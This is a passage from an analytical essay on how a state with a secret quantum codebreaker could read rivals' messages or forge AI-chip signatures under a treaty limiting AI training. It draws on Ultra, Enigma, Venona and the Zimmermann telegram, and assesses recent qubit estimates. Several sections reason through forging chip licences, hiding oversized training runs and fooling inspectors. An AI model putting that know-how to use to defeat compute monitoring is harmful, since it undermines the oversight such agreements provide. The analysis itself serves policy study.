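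State A would face the same limit, because reading State B's messages would show it only what officials there believe, which may differ from what the chips are doing. If a company in State B exceeded the training limit without telling its government, officials would write that everything was in order, and State A would trust their messages more because it had read them in secret.

The British also ran into trouble when they acted on what they read. Decrypts showed that the Japanese navy ministry was trying to block the compromise, so London and Washington pressed the government in Tokyo to accept it. Ferris concludes that Tokyo would have accepted it anyway and that the pressure only annoyed the Japanese who already sided with the British and Americans. The Japanese press soon found out about the pressure. About ten years later, in 1930 and 1931, both the pressure and Yardley's work at Washington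 became public. Ferris argues that this publicity discredited the naval treaties and the Japanese liberals who had signed them.

### Ultra's rules for using a secret

Britain had much more to lose in the Second World War. Ultra was its name for intelligence from the enemy's high-grade ciphers, above all Enigma, a German machine that scrambled each letter through rotating wheels. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park could lose the ability to read Enigma messages if Germany changed the machine, so the British made rules about who could know of Ultra and how they could act on it.

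Few people saw the messages. Special liaison units, small teams attached to the main headquarters in the field, showed the messages to named commanders and then took them back or burned them. Officers who knew the source had to stay away from places where the enemy might capture them. Most of the soldiers and sailors who benefited did not know that Ultra existed.

Any attack based on decrypts also needed another explanation. When decrypts revealed the route of a convoy carrying supplies to the German army in North Africa, the British would send a reconnaissance aircraft to find the convoy and let its crews see the aircraft. When the bombers or submarines arrived, the crews thought the aircraft had given them away. British diplomats had also concealed their source in 1930, when they gave Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, conclusions they had drawn from decrypts without telling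 him where they came from. Stimson had closed Yardley's bureau a few months earlier because, as he later put it, gentlemen should not read each other's mail.

Sometimes the British chose not to attack. In June 1941 decrypts revealed the positions of ships that had gone out to supply the battleship *Bismarck* and other German raiders. The Admiralty decided to spare two of them, the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim*, because losing all of them within days would look suspicious. British warships then ran into both by accident, and Germany lost them anyway. The Admiralty also had to talk the Royal Air Force out of shooting down German weather aircraft, without being able to say why. These aircraft sent their reports in a fairly weak cipher, and shore stations repeated them word for word in the naval Enigma, which gave the codebreakers known text to work from.

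Ultra also depended on secure ciphers, because the Allies had to send decrypts between Britain, America and the front. Germany could not read the high-grade systems they used. The US Army Security Agency's *Notes on German High Level Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1946), a study of captured German documents and interrogations, gives this as one reason Germany never learned of Ultra.

Britain had been less careful before the war, and its lapses show how easily such a secret can be lost. Ramsay MacDonald, the prime minister during the London conference, gave the Americans word-for-word copies of British telegrams, which could have helped them break the codes used for those telegrams. Later, probably in 1933, he warned an American diplomat that decoded embassy messages reached British ministers' desks by the next morning. Ferris reports that American officials took British codebreaking far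 more seriously at the next naval conference, in 1936.

State A could follow most of Ultra's rules. If it read that inspectors were coming to a site on Thursday and needed to move some chips on Wednesday, it would want another explanation for the lorries, such as a burst pipe or a planned server replacement. It might occasionally let inspectors find a small violation, since they may become suspicious if they never find anything. It would send its decrypts to very few people, using a cipher that its own quantum computer could not break.

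### The Coventry legend

The best-known story about protecting Ultra is that Winston Churchill let the Luftwaffe destroy Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940 rather than reveal that Britain was reading German signals. The story spread from F. W. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* (1974). Winterbotham had helped run Ultra's distribution but wrote largely from memory. In his account, the British learned the city's name from a decrypt that afternoon, in time to warn it.

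The wartime files, which Harry Hinsley and his colleagues used for the British official history of intelligence a few years later, do not support this. Decrypts warned of a large raid code-named Moonlight Sonata, but Air Ministry intelligence thought the likely target was London or the south-east. A captured German airman had mentioned Coventry and Birmingham, but the ministry gave that less weight. Churchill set out for the country that afternoon, read the latest warning in his car and turned back because he expected the bombs to fall on London. The British did not work out where the radio beams guiding the bombers crossed until that afternoon. They tried to jam the beams and sent up fighters, but neither did much good, and more than 500 people died.

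The British mostly acted on what they read, and took care to provide a cover story. The documented sacrifices were two supply ships and some weather aircraft. State A might behave similarly, so acting to protect itself would not prove that it had no such secret. The legend suggests otherwise, because it implies that a state will accept any loss to keep such a secret.

### Why German inquiries cleared Enigma

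Germany repeatedly investigated the security of Enigma, with good reason. In 1939 its forces found evidence in Poland, including decrypted messages, that Polish codebreakers had been reading Enigma traffic. Meyer writes in *Der Fall WICHER*, an NSA article on the case, that the Germans could not learn from documents or interrogations how the Poles had done it. They changed some procedures and dropped the matter. They reopened it in 1942 and 1943 and decided that the weak point had been the indicator system, the groups at the start of a message that showed the receiver how to set the machine. The Army Security Agency notes that this was partly right. The investigators stopped worrying because Germany had replaced that system in 1940.

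In September 1941 Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, noticed that convoys were slipping past his patrol lines. He asked the naval war staff whether the enemy might have the cipher. The staff replied on 19 September that "a penetration of our cipher does not come into question", according to an account published by the Naval Submarine League. It still tightened security and opened an inquiry. By then the British were reading U-boat messages about 41 hours after transmission, and by October the delay was about 26 hours. The inquiry found no problems, according to Exeter University's Centre for Maritime Historical Studies, which summarises Timothy Mulligan's 1985 article on it.

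In 1943 a spy in the US Navy Department reported that the Allies were reading U-boat ciphers. The German naval security service answered that continuous reading was impossible, but that the enemy might have recovered cipher material from a sunken U-boat, and it changed the cipher settings.

Each time, another explanation was available. Allied radar and direction-finding were also sinking U-boats, so they could account for losses that codebreaking had helped to cause. Dönitz still believed this at his Nuremberg trial in 1946, where he told the court that losses had jumped by 300 per cent once Allied aircraft had radar. The Army Security Agency wrote during the trial that the real reason was still a closely kept secret.

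The investigators also relied largely on theory. *Delusions of Intelligence*, a history by R. A. Ratcliff, mentions that Enigma's manufacturer advertised more than 15 million million possible substitutions for each letter. That figure is accurate but irrelevant, because codebreakers do not try the settings one by one. Ratcliff (2003), in *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, blames this false confidence on neglect of the practical mathematics of cipher machines. German analysts knew by 1943 that someone with a crib, a correctly guessed stretch of the original message, could in theory work out the settings of the army's machine. One of them calculated that the army could safely send 20,000 letters a day. But they never tried to break a day's real traffic, so they did not learn how many cribs a busy army's messages provide.

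In 1944 Hans-Joachim Frowein, a lieutenant in the navy's signal security service, came very close when he proposed a method that used punched cards and ordinary IBM sorting machines. It needed 70,000 cards, which the enemy could have prepared at the start of the war, and about 220 machine-hours to test one crib. Ten sorters could have done that in a day. The Army Security Agency calls the method slow but practical, and it was only one officer's first attempt.

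A report of 10 July 1944, apparently by the same service, explains why nobody acted on such ideas. It accepted that a machine for breaking Enigma was conceivable, but said Germany neither had one nor planned one, because the question did not seem to justify building something so difficult. The report assumed that the enemy would be no more willing than Germany to spend what such a machine required. By then, Britain and the United States had built large numbers of these machines, called bombes.

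An investigator in State B could easily reason as the Germans did. Since no public machine can derive a 384-bit key and State B's own laboratories are years away from building one, the investigator would conclude that the odd signature in the file probably came from a bribed technician. This is sensible, because a bribed technician is usually the right explanation, and a government that assumed every machine its engineers could imagine already existed would have no ciphers left to use. The Germans' mistake was to assume that because they had not built a machine that could break their cipher, the enemy had not either.

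Accounts differ on how much Germany knew. The Army Security Agency wrote in 1946 that Germany never became aware of the break. Meyer, writing later, finds that by 1944 the Germans "acted and spoke as if they knew" that the Allies were reading Enigma. Both can be partly right. German officers had doubts, and an air force general lowered his confidence in the machine from 100 per cent to 80, but they lacked proof strong enough to make them replace tens of thousands of machines in the middle of a war. They had a remedy, a rotor whose settings the operator could vary. The Army Security Agency thought it would probably have stopped the Allies from reading Enigma after 1942 if Germany had made enough of them. State B is in a similar position with post-quantum signatures in its data centres. The design exists, but replacement is expensive and the case for hurrying rests on inference.

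### Twenty-nine years of silence

Britain kept Ultra secret long after the war, but parts of the story came out earlier than the rest. *Postwar disclosures* (2009) lists two books from 1967. A Polish history by Władysław Kozaczuk reported that Polish codebreakers had broken Enigma before the war, and David Kahn's *The Codebreakers* mentioned in passing that the Allies had been reading Enigma messages. Few people seem to have noticed these disclosures. Winterbotham's book made the story famous in 1974, 29 years after the German surrender.

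A popular explanation for the long silence is that Britain gave or sold captured Enigmas to other governments, often former colonies, and then read their messages for decades. Grobman states as fact that dozens of governments received the machines, and cites this as a warning about quantum computers. If the story were true, it would be a very close precedent for State A.

There is little evidence for this story. ScienceBlogs' *Did the British sell Enigmas to third world countries?* describes how Mark Baldwin, a British Enigma expert, tried to trace it. He found several books that repeat it and none that prove it. When he asked a gathering that included many Enigma specialists, they could cite only 30 machines that ended up in Israel and one in an American collection that came from Argentina. Nobody could say which governments had bought the others, which models they received or how long they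 used them. Collectors now pay enormous sums for an Enigma, so one would expect more to have turned up in Africa or the Middle East. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Crypto AG and CIA project exposed* flatly denies that any went to African colonies, but gives no source.

War History Online's *Code-Breaking Machines Were Not Destroyed After WWII As Previously Believed* reports documents from GCHQ, Bletchley Park's successor, showing that it kept 50 bombes and 20 Enigmas until 1959. Britain could therefore have read such traffic in the 1950s. This weakens the sceptics' argument that Britain could not have read the messages because Churchill had ordered the bombes destroyed. The customers in the story, however, have still not been identified.

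In the one well-documented case, East Germany kept using Enigmas already in the country, so no sale was needed. By the early 1950s only its police in Berlin still had them. NSA's *The Last Days of the Enigma* describes how the United States read this network's messages until the mid-1950s. The messages reported fire damage and minor arrests, and the analysts could not understand why their superiors gave the traffic such high priority. The likely reason is that the Americans and British were digging a tunnel under Berlin to tap Soviet cables, and a police report might have shown that the East Germans had noticed. The navy ran its bombe for the last time in 1956.

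The case of the Berlin police supports a modest version of the popular story. Because the Allies did not reveal in 1945 that they had broken its cipher, at least one government kept using it, and the Allies could keep reading it for about ten years. State A could hope for the same after State B's engineers have moved the important systems to new cryptography but overlooked a few old ones.

### Why a reader would seldom forge

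A decrypted message stays with State A, but a forged one has no effect unless it reaches someone else, who can keep it indefinitely. The recipient can compare it with power records, purchase ledgers and the memories of retired engineers, and can do so again in 20 years, when they know more about quantum computers.

If State A were exposed, State B would hurry to replace its vulnerable encryption, and the reading would stop. State A therefore risks the reading each time it forges. Put as a rule, it should forge only if

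G > p × r × T

where G is what the forgery gains, p is the chance that it exposes the machine, r is what a year of reading is worth, and T is the number of years the reading would otherwise last. Suppose that p is 10 per cent and that State B will take eight more years to change its encryption. The forgery then has to be worth more than 0.8 of a year's reading. If State A makes ten such forgeries and the risks are independent, its chance of staying hidden through all of them is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the compounding is real, and it argues for few forgeries and good ones.

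The most dangerous forgery for State A is one that frames State B, because State B knows what its own chips did. State C would have only one government's word against another's, but State B would see a valid signature that its chip never made and know that someone had stolen or computed the key. Forging reports from State A's own chips is less dangerous, since nobody outside State A knows what the true reports would have contained. But hiding a training run takes thousands of forged reports, and they all go into State B's archive.

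Reading secrets also carries risk once State A acts on what it reads. The loss of the *Bismarck*'s supply ships was evidence that a code had been broken, and so would be chips leaving a site the day before every inspection. But State A can learn from what it reads without acting on it, whereas a forgery is useless unless someone sees it.

So restraint would usually make sense, but states sometimes risk exposing a source to hit one target. In April 1943 American codebreakers read the itinerary of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the Japanese fleet and had led the naval hardliners in Japan's delegation to the London conference. American fighters shot down his aircraft over Bougainville, at the edge of their range and almost exactly on his timetable. The Americans spread a story about coastal lookouts, and Japan did not conclude that they had broken its naval code. The Americans could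 not have counted on that, but they judged that killing Yamamoto was worth the risk.

State A might judge the same of a single forged licence. If the licence let a hidden data centre run at full speed, and State A believed that the model it trained there would put it permanently ahead, G could exceed the value of any number of years of reading. The forgery would also be fairly safe if the chips checked the licence offline and no auditor saw it. Framing could be worthwhile in a crisis, when State A wants a pretext to leave the agreement and the accusation has to be believed for only a week. In either case, exposure would hurt State A less than it seems, because it could go on decrypting the traffic it had already recorded.

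The rule also predicts that State A will grow bolder with time. As State B's changeover approaches, T shrinks towards zero and State A has less intelligence left to lose. The order of the changeover makes this worse. Engineers have good reason to replace encryption first, since an adversary can record messages today and decrypt them later. Post-quantum key agreement is already spreading, while the identity keys in AI chips probably still use elliptic curves. State B could therefore protect its messages several years before its signatures. During those years, State A could still forge the signatures it needed and would have little intelligence left to lose if it were discovered.

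## Knowing what cannot be shown: Venona and the Zimmermann telegram

In most of the examples so far, State A has been the one cheating. Suppose instead that it keeps the agreement and, while reading State B's traffic, finds messages in which an official tells a company to continue a training run far above the limit. State A now knows that State B is cheating, but to act on this under the agreement, it has to convince State C, which will ask how State A found out. A truthful answer reveals the quantum computer, and State B will then hurry to replace its encryption.

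The United States had the same problem with Soviet spies in the 1940s and mostly kept quiet. Britain had it in 1917 with a German telegram, which it managed to publish.

### Pads printed twice

Venona was the last of several code names for the American effort to read telegrams between Moscow and Soviet missions abroad. The army had been collecting the telegrams since 1939. On 1 February 1943 Gene Grabeel, a schoolteacher until a few weeks earlier, began sorting them at Arlington Hall, the army's codebreaking headquarters outside Washington. The colonel who ordered the work worried that Stalin might make a separate peace with Hitler, according to *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a joint publication of the NSA and the CIA.

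A Soviet clerk disguised each message twice. He first used a codebook to replace every word or phrase with a four-digit number. He then added digits from a one-time pad, a booklet of random digits that only he and the recipient had. He added without carrying, so 9 + 3 gives 2. If the codebook has 0950 for "battleship" and the next digits on the pad are 7384, the clerk sends 7234. An eavesdropper learns nothing from this, because each of the 10,000 possible code numbers has one pad entry that turns it into 7234, and all pad entries are equally likely. More computing power, including a CRQC, would not help.

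This protection fails if a second clerk uses the same pad digits. Suppose he adds 7384 to the code number 2716 and sends 9090. Subtracting the first telegram from the second, again without carrying, gives 2866, which is also the difference between 2716 and 0950. The pad has dropped out. An analyst who suspects that the first code number is 0950, perhaps because it is common in this traffic, can work out that the second is 2716 and the pad digits were 7384. (The real pads printed their digits in fives, which complicates the bookkeeping but not the idea.)

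For a few months in early 1942, while the German army was deep in Russia, the KGB's cryptographic centre printed more than 35,000 pad pages twice and bound the copies into different pads. (Histories of Venona use the name KGB, though the agency had other names then.) Nobody outside the KGB knows why. Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in peacetime, found the first signs of this duplication in trade telegrams in autumn 1943. A year later, his colleagues found that KGB telegrams used some of the same pages as the trade telegrams.

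Removing the pad digits exposed only the code numbers, and Arlington Hall did not have the codebook. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, began reconstructing it in 1946. The first phrase he recovered, from a two-year-old telegram, appeared to be "Defense will not win wars". On 20 December he read part of another telegram, which listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. The names included a "John Newman", presumably John von Neumann, and a "Werner Eisenberg", presumably Werner Heisenberg, who was working for Germany.

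The project had produced about 3,000 translations, many of them partial, by the time it closed in 1980. NSA's *Venona Story* (2019) says that the codebreakers could read 49 per cent of the telegrams that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, 15 per cent of those from 1943 and 1.8 per cent of those from 1942. They never read one at the time it was sent. *The Venona Breakthrough*, a chapter of a once top-secret NSA history, notes that the analysts had probably expected the old telegrams to help them read current ones, but they could read only the old ones.

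### From a cover name to a confession

The telegrams usually referred to agents by cover names. Gardner's first report on these names, in the summer of 1947, mentioned a man called LIBERAL, formerly ANTENNA, whose 29-year-old wife was named Ethel. From 1948, Robert Lamphere of the FBI worked through such clues with Gardner. *Venona* (Hatch, 2022) quotes Lamphere, who later wrote that he held a set of keys to the enemy's house and had no idea where the corridors would lead.

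One line of investigation led to Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos and was now employed in Britain. A scientist on the project appeared in the telegrams under the code name REST and later CHARLES, and one telegram quoted a scientific paper. In September 1949 the FBI established that Fuchs had written the paper. British interrogators could not show him the telegram, so they talked to him for several weeks, and in January 1950 he confessed. A court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

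Fuchs's information led the FBI to his courier, Harry Gold, and Gold in turn led it to David Greenglass, a soldier who had been posted at Los Alamos. Greenglass confessed on 15 June 1950 and named his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Within two weeks the FBI had matched Rosenberg with LIBERAL. A jury convicted Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1951, and the government executed them in 1953.

The jury heard from Greenglass and his wife but did not know about the telegrams. Decades later, Greenglass admitted that he had testified falsely about Ethel typing up his notes. Evidence used in place of a secret source can therefore be less reliable than the source, especially when it comes from a frightened accomplice.

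Evidence that can be shown may also never turn up. Gardner translated a 1944 telegram about the recruitment of Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos. Unlike Fuchs, who had also given away atomic secrets, Hall did not confess when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and nobody charged him.

### Why the telegrams stayed out of court

In March 1949 the FBI made its first arrest from a Venona lead. Judith Coplon, an analyst at the Justice Department, was carrying documents that the FBI had sent through her office as bait. Benson and Warner report that FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, or possibly someone above him, forbade the FBI's witnesses to mention the telegrams at her trial. Lamphere told the court that the FBI had suspected her because of a "confidential informant" that was not a wiretap. Appeal courts overturned both her convictions on procedural grounds.

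Secrecy was one obstacle to using the telegrams in court, and their weakness as evidence was another. In 1956 Alan Belmont, the FBI's third most senior official, considered whether prosecutors could use them and decided against it. The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold* quotes his memo at length. A defence lawyer would object that the telegrams were hearsay. They were also full of gaps, and the codebreakers had assumed the meanings of some words, so any translation might later change radically.

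Cover names made this worse. The FBI had first matched ANTENNA with a different New Yorker, who was about the right age, had a communist background and a wife named Ethel, and had studied at the right college and worked for the army at the right base. In its final translation, the telegram behind most of those details turned out to describe a third man, Alfred Sarant, whom ANTENNA had suggested as a recruit.

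The Nation goes too far when it treats the wish to protect the secret as a cover story for these weaknesses. Belmont gave both reasons, and the ban at Coplon's trial came seven years before his memo. But prosecutors would have struggled to use the telegrams even if nobody had minded publishing them. The Nation also rightly notes that the codebreakers filled gaps with names from FBI files, and that many of those names had come from the defectors Elizabeth Bentley and Whittaker Chambers. When historians find that the telegrams agree with the defectors, part of that agreement may therefore be circular.

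### Moscow knew first

The Soviet Union had a hint of the work within about a year of its start. In spring 1944 Lauchlin Currie, an aide to President Roosevelt, apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. On 1 May the KGB changed how its telegrams showed where on the pad to start. Benson and Warner think its cryptographers did this to satisfy worried superiors. The new system left the page numbers in plain view, which made Arlington Hall's work easier.

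William Weisband was a much more serious leak. He spoke fluent Russian, had reportedly been a KGB agent since 1934, and from 1945 worked in Arlington Hall's Russian section, where he could move around freely. Gardner remembered Weisband watching him extract the names of the atomic scientists. By 1947 Weisband could have told Moscow that its telegrams were readable.

In autumn 1949 Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet agent, arrived in Washington as liaison and began to receive the translations as part of his job. His warnings helped the KGB protect some of its people. In May 1951 Donald Maclean, a British diplomat, escaped to the Soviet Union soon after investigators concluded that he was the agent HOMER.

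The FBI found out about Weisband in 1950 from a man who had once spied for him. Weisband denied everything. A court jailed him for a year for failing to appear before a grand jury, but the government never prosecuted him for espionage, presumably because it would have had to explain in court what he had given away.

As NSA points out, Moscow could not get the telegrams back, and by the time it understood its mistake it had already used most of the duplicate pages. But NSA also says that Weisband did very grave damage to other American work on Soviet communications, including work on current traffic.

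By 1950 the Soviet government knew about the break, and the American government had good reason to think it did. The public knew only of Bentley's remark in 1948 about Currie and a Russian code. Lamphere described the project in a 1986 memoir, and the NSA released the first translations in July 1995. According to History News Network, the release came largely because Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan pressed for it.

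Meanwhile, Americans argued about the spy cases without the best evidence. Benson and Warner write that the secrecy "carried a political and social price". Senator Joseph McCarthy could accuse officials of treason on flimsy grounds, and people who disliked him could suppose that the Rosenbergs were scapegoats. Even some experienced intelligence officers without access to the telegrams attributed the cases to McCarthyite hysteria.

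President Truman may have been one of those not told about Venona. General Omar Bradley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 1949 that he would take responsibility for telling the president if the contents of the decrypted messages required it. In *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence, 2000), Michael Warner finds that in October 1950 the FBI sent the White House a "carefully paraphrased" identification of Harry Dexter White, a former Treasury official, as a Soviet spy. Warner thinks it more likely that Truman never heard of Venona than that he heard of it and ignored it. Truman kept insisting that wartime espionage had been insignificant.

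Benson and Warner call the continued secrecy "not illogical", since the Korean War was under way and any advantage over the Soviets seemed too valuable to give up. *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says there was no valid security reason for it once Moscow knew about the codebreaking. Benson and Warner's argument is plausible for the early 1950s, though hard to extend to 1995, because in those early years Moscow did not know exactly which telegrams the codebreakers had read or would read next, and some agents were still at large.

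### The telegram Britain could publish

On 16 January 1917 Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign secretary, telegraphed his ambassador in Washington a message for the German minister in Mexico. Germany was about to let its submarines sink merchant ships without warning, which might bring the United States into the war. If it did, the minister was to offer Mexico an alliance, money, and help in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

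Room 40, the codebreaking section of the British Admiralty, soon had part of the text. Britain badly wanted the Americans to see it, but had to hide that it could read German diplomatic codes and that it had taken the telegram from the American government's cable. President Wilson was letting German diplomats use that cable for peace talks.

Admiral Reginald Hall, the head of naval intelligence, reasoned that the German embassy in Washington must have sent the message on to Mexico by commercial telegraph. A British agent got a copy from the telegraph office in Mexico City. The embassy had put the message into an older code because the legation in Mexico did not have the newer one. Room 40 knew the older code much better, so Britain now had a fuller text. This copy also had a different date and heading. If the Germans compared the published wording with their files, the differences would suggest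 that someone had stolen the message on the other side of the Atlantic. They did suspect a leak there, and they kept trusting their codes.

American newspapers printed the telegram on 1 March. Many readers thought it was a British forgery, with some reason, since Britain was desperate for American help. Wilson's officials had better evidence, because they had obtained the coded telegram from Western Union in Washington and an American diplomat in London had decoded it with British help. The government could truthfully say that its own people had decoded the telegram, but the public still had to take the government's word. On 3 March Zimmermann himself confirmed that the telegram was real, telling reporters, "I cannot deny it. It is true." The United States declared war on 6 April, though the sinking of its ships mattered at least as much as the telegram.

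### What State A could do with its proof

State A can stay silent, which lets it keep reading State B's messages and quietly prepare for the day State B finishes its model. But the training run continues, and the few officials who have seen the messages will press for a tougher policy without being able to explain why to the legislature, or perhaps to the rest of the cabinet. Silence is probably right if the violation is small, but if it could give State B a lasting lead, State A would lose most of what the agreement was meant to secure.

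A cover source is usually better. State A can use the decrypted messages to work out where to look, then ask to inspect that building, check that site's power readings or approach an engineer named in the messages. The FBI used Venona this way, and the British sent reconnaissance aircraft over convoys for a similar reason. State A could also do as Hall did and look for the same instruction somewhere it could steal it by ordinary means, such as a contractor's mailbox or a filing cabinet at the company. It would then reveal that it spies, which other states already assume, but not that it has a quantum computer.

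State A could reveal its codebreaking by choosing inspection sites too accurately. Suppose State B has 200 declared data centres, four of them are breaking the limit, and State A asks to visit three of those four. The chance of picking three offenders by luck is about 1 in 330,000. To hide what it knows, State A would have to use most of its inspections on innocent sites, and the agreement may allow too few a year for that. The engineer may refuse to talk, as Hall did.

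If both methods fail, State A can publish the messages themselves, and State B will call them forgeries. Suppose the official signed his instruction with an elliptic-curve key. As long as State C thinks nobody can forge such signatures, the signature is excellent proof, and State A only needs a plausible story about an informant who copied the file. Once State A admits that it got the messages by using a CRQC, the signature stops being proof, because State A could have forged it.

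Western Union's copy of the Zimmermann telegram suggests a way round this. State C, or a telephone company it trusts, may have its own recording of State B's encrypted traffic. State A could hand over the derived key for that one connection, and State C could check that it matches the public key in the recording, then decrypt the traffic on its own. State A could not have chosen a different key to change what the old traffic says, since only one private key fits each public key. State C would still need to know where the traffic came from, because State A might have impersonated one end of the conversation at the time. Handing over the key would also show State C that State A has a working machine, so this method suits only a state that has decided to give up the secret.

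State B might also confess, as Zimmermann did for reasons historians still argue about. But a government accused of breaking a treaty has strong reasons to deny it.

### An error in use and a break in the method

Soviet messages could be broken because some one-time pad pages were mistakenly printed more than once. Messages encrypted with pages that the KGB used only once are as unreadable now as they were in 1942, which is why the translations mark many passages as "unrecoverable". The Soviet Union could fix the problem by printing its pads properly. State B would have no such mistake to correct, so it would have to replace RSA and elliptic curves everywhere it used them.

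State A's evidence would also be better than Arlington Hall's. A modern message decrypts completely, so Belmont's worries about gaps and guessed words would mostly disappear, although people breaking a treaty may well use cover names.

But State A would have more to lose by showing it. Venona was a fixed collection of telegrams from the 1940s, and the United States still kept it secret for half a century. A machine that could keep decrypting new messages would be worth far more, so the officials in charge of it would argue even harder for secrecy, and in most cases they would probably win.

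Another difference is that a state whose machine can also forge signatures would face more suspicion of forgery than Arlington Hall did. Arlington Hall could not have planted a false telegram in Moscow's files. It could in principle have invented a translation, because with a one-time pad some set of digits turns any telegram into any text. But the published translations have to fit one another, since the same pad digits must make sense of two telegrams and one codebook must make sense of thousands. Even The Nation, which distrusts much of what others have concluded from the telegrams, accepts that they are not forgeries.

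The leaks would probably happen in much the same way. Currie, Weisband and Philby only needed to be near people who were reading the results; they did not need to understand the mathematics. State A would need translators, analysts and perhaps an ally's liaison officer, and any of them could tell State B about the codebreaking without understanding quantum computing.

State B would then have a secret source of its own to protect. Benson and Warner describe Moscow facing the same problem: it had to be careful about rescuing its spies in case it exposed Weisband and Philby. If State B suddenly replaced its encryption, State A would start looking for the informant. State B might instead keep the old encryption for a few more months and use it to send false messages. The instruction to carry on with the training run could be one of them, written to provoke State A into making an accusation that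 inspectors would disprove.

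## Whether a state could build a quantum codebreaker in secret

Most of what State A could do with its machine depends on nobody knowing it exists. In *When a Quantum Computer Is Able to Break Our Encryption*, Parker (2023), a physicist at the American research institute RAND, thought it "extremely unlikely" that any organisation would develop a CRQC in secret, and gave four reasons.

A secret project would have to get ahead of industry. Companies want quantum computers for designing drugs and materials, and American start-ups had raised over $1.2 billion by 2023. These firms have to describe their machines in some detail to win customers. The leading experts are also few and well known, so colleagues would notice if many of them changed jobs or stopped publishing. The machine might draw 125 megawatts, a good part of what a coal-fired power station produces. Useful commercial applications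 should need smaller machines than codebreaking does, so the public would see those applications first. A government that did beat industry would give up billions of dollars by keeping its machine for spying.

As an example of how such news gets out, Parker cites a 2019 Google paper that reported the first quantum computer to beat the fastest supercomputer at a mathematical problem. Google kept the result quiet, but a month before publication a NASA employee involved in the research accidentally put a draft on a public website. The draft was up for only a few hours, but most experts had read it by the time the paper came out. The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Google was about to publish anyway and had partners outside the company, and because nobody can cite secrets that never leaked as counterexamples.

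### Half a million qubits or 26,000 atoms

Estimates of the machine's size have fallen considerably since 2023. In current designs, about one in every thousand qubit operations goes wrong, so a quantum computer must combine many physical qubits (the actual circuits or atoms) into each reliable logical qubit. Schrottenloher recounts that in 2021 researchers expected to need 20 million physical qubits to break a 2048-bit RSA key, and that a later estimate lowered this to one million.

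Two papers gave lower estimates at the end of March 2026. The Google group (Babbush and colleagues) estimated that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. Their smaller design has 1,200 logical qubits, so each logical qubit would need about 400 physical qubits. The hardware would be a scaled-up version of Google's existing processors, whose qubits sit on a flat chip and connect only to their nearest neighbours.

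Oratomic, a company in California, proposed using atoms instead. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, a paper by its researchers, describes machines of roughly 10,000 to 26,000 atoms for the same job. Laser beams hold the atoms and can move them, so any atom can interact with any other. This allows much denser error correction, in which about three physical qubits in memory store one logical qubit. However, these machines would run more slowly. The team assumes that the machine can check for errors once every millisecond, but recent experiments took several times as long.

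Both estimates are for 256-bit keys, and NVIDIA's 384-bit keys would need about half as many qubits again.

The public machines are much smaller. In March 2026 the most advanced processors had at most a few hundred physical qubits, according to Oratomic's team. Laboratories had run error-corrected operations on up to about 500 atoms and held 6,100 atoms in an array without computing with them. Companies may have passed those records since, but by December nobody had publicly shown a machine that could break a key in real use. To build one in secret, State A would have needed about a thousand times as many superconducting qubits as the best public processors had in March, or 20 to 50 times as many atoms as laboratories had used in error-corrected operations.

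The National reported in October that experts consulted by the US Government Accountability Office put a low probability on anyone building a CRQC within ten years. Craig Gidney, one of the Google paper's authors, is more concerned. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he puts the chance of a CRQC "within years" above 10 per cent but not above 50. These views may be compatible, depending on what the experts meant by "low", and neither is specifically about secret machines.

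The smaller estimates weaken the argument from electricity more than any other. Parker's essay does not give the size of the machine behind the 125 megawatts. If it had 20 million qubits, the usual estimate when he wrote, each qubit accounted for about 6 watts, and a machine with 500,000 would draw about 3 megawatts. That is as much as 3,000 data-centre GPUs use, and State A already has 100,000. This calculation is rough, because the power used by refrigeration and control equipment need not fall in proportion to the number of qubits. But even at five times that figure, the machine would look like an ordinary data centre to anyone studying the grid. The power used per superconducting qubit is a poor guide to the power used per atomic qubit, but it would be surprising if a machine with 26,000 atomic qubits needed a power station.

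Parker conceded that a national government might manage to hide even the larger machine.

### Rich companies, scarce experts and useful chemistry

Since 2023, it has become harder for a state to get ahead of industry. IBM has committed more than $10 billion, according to War on the Rocks, and the company with the most detailed plan aims to build a machine that can correct its own errors before 2030. A state laboratory would have to beat such companies while buying from the same suppliers, since only a handful of firms make some of the specialised parts. This is still Parker's best argument, but it has less force in a country where the state owns the leading laboratories, because they have no customers to impress and the government can take over whatever they build.

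The experts' absence would also be less obvious in such a country, because State A's best physicists may already work in state laboratories and could go on publishing about something else. Parker himself expected this warning sign to fade as the field grew and more of its work became commercially confidential. His precedent is the Manhattan Project, when outsiders could tell that the leading physicists had stopped publishing. But Moscow learned how to build a bomb from Fuchs and other people inside the project, not from the gaps in the journals.

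The prediction that profitable uses would arrive first has held up less well. Parker cited an analysis in which modelling a catalyst for capturing carbon dioxide took 20 per cent as many qubits as codebreaking. If the codebreaking machine in that comparison had 20 million qubits, the catalyst needed 4 million, eight times Google's new figure for breaking elliptic-curve keys. Estimates for chemistry have also been falling, as Babbush and colleagues show, so the catalyst may well need far fewer than 4 million. Even so, chemistry may no longer need fewer qubits than codebreaking, and that gap was supposed to give the public warning. Elliptic-curve keys, which most AI chips use for signing, are also easier for a quantum computer to break than RSA keys of similar strength against ordinary computers, because they are much shorter.

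As for the billions that State A would give up, governments keep plenty of expensive things out of commercial use, spy satellites among them.

### Google's withheld circuits

Parker also assumed that companies would publish as they advanced. The Google paper was a first sign that they might stop.

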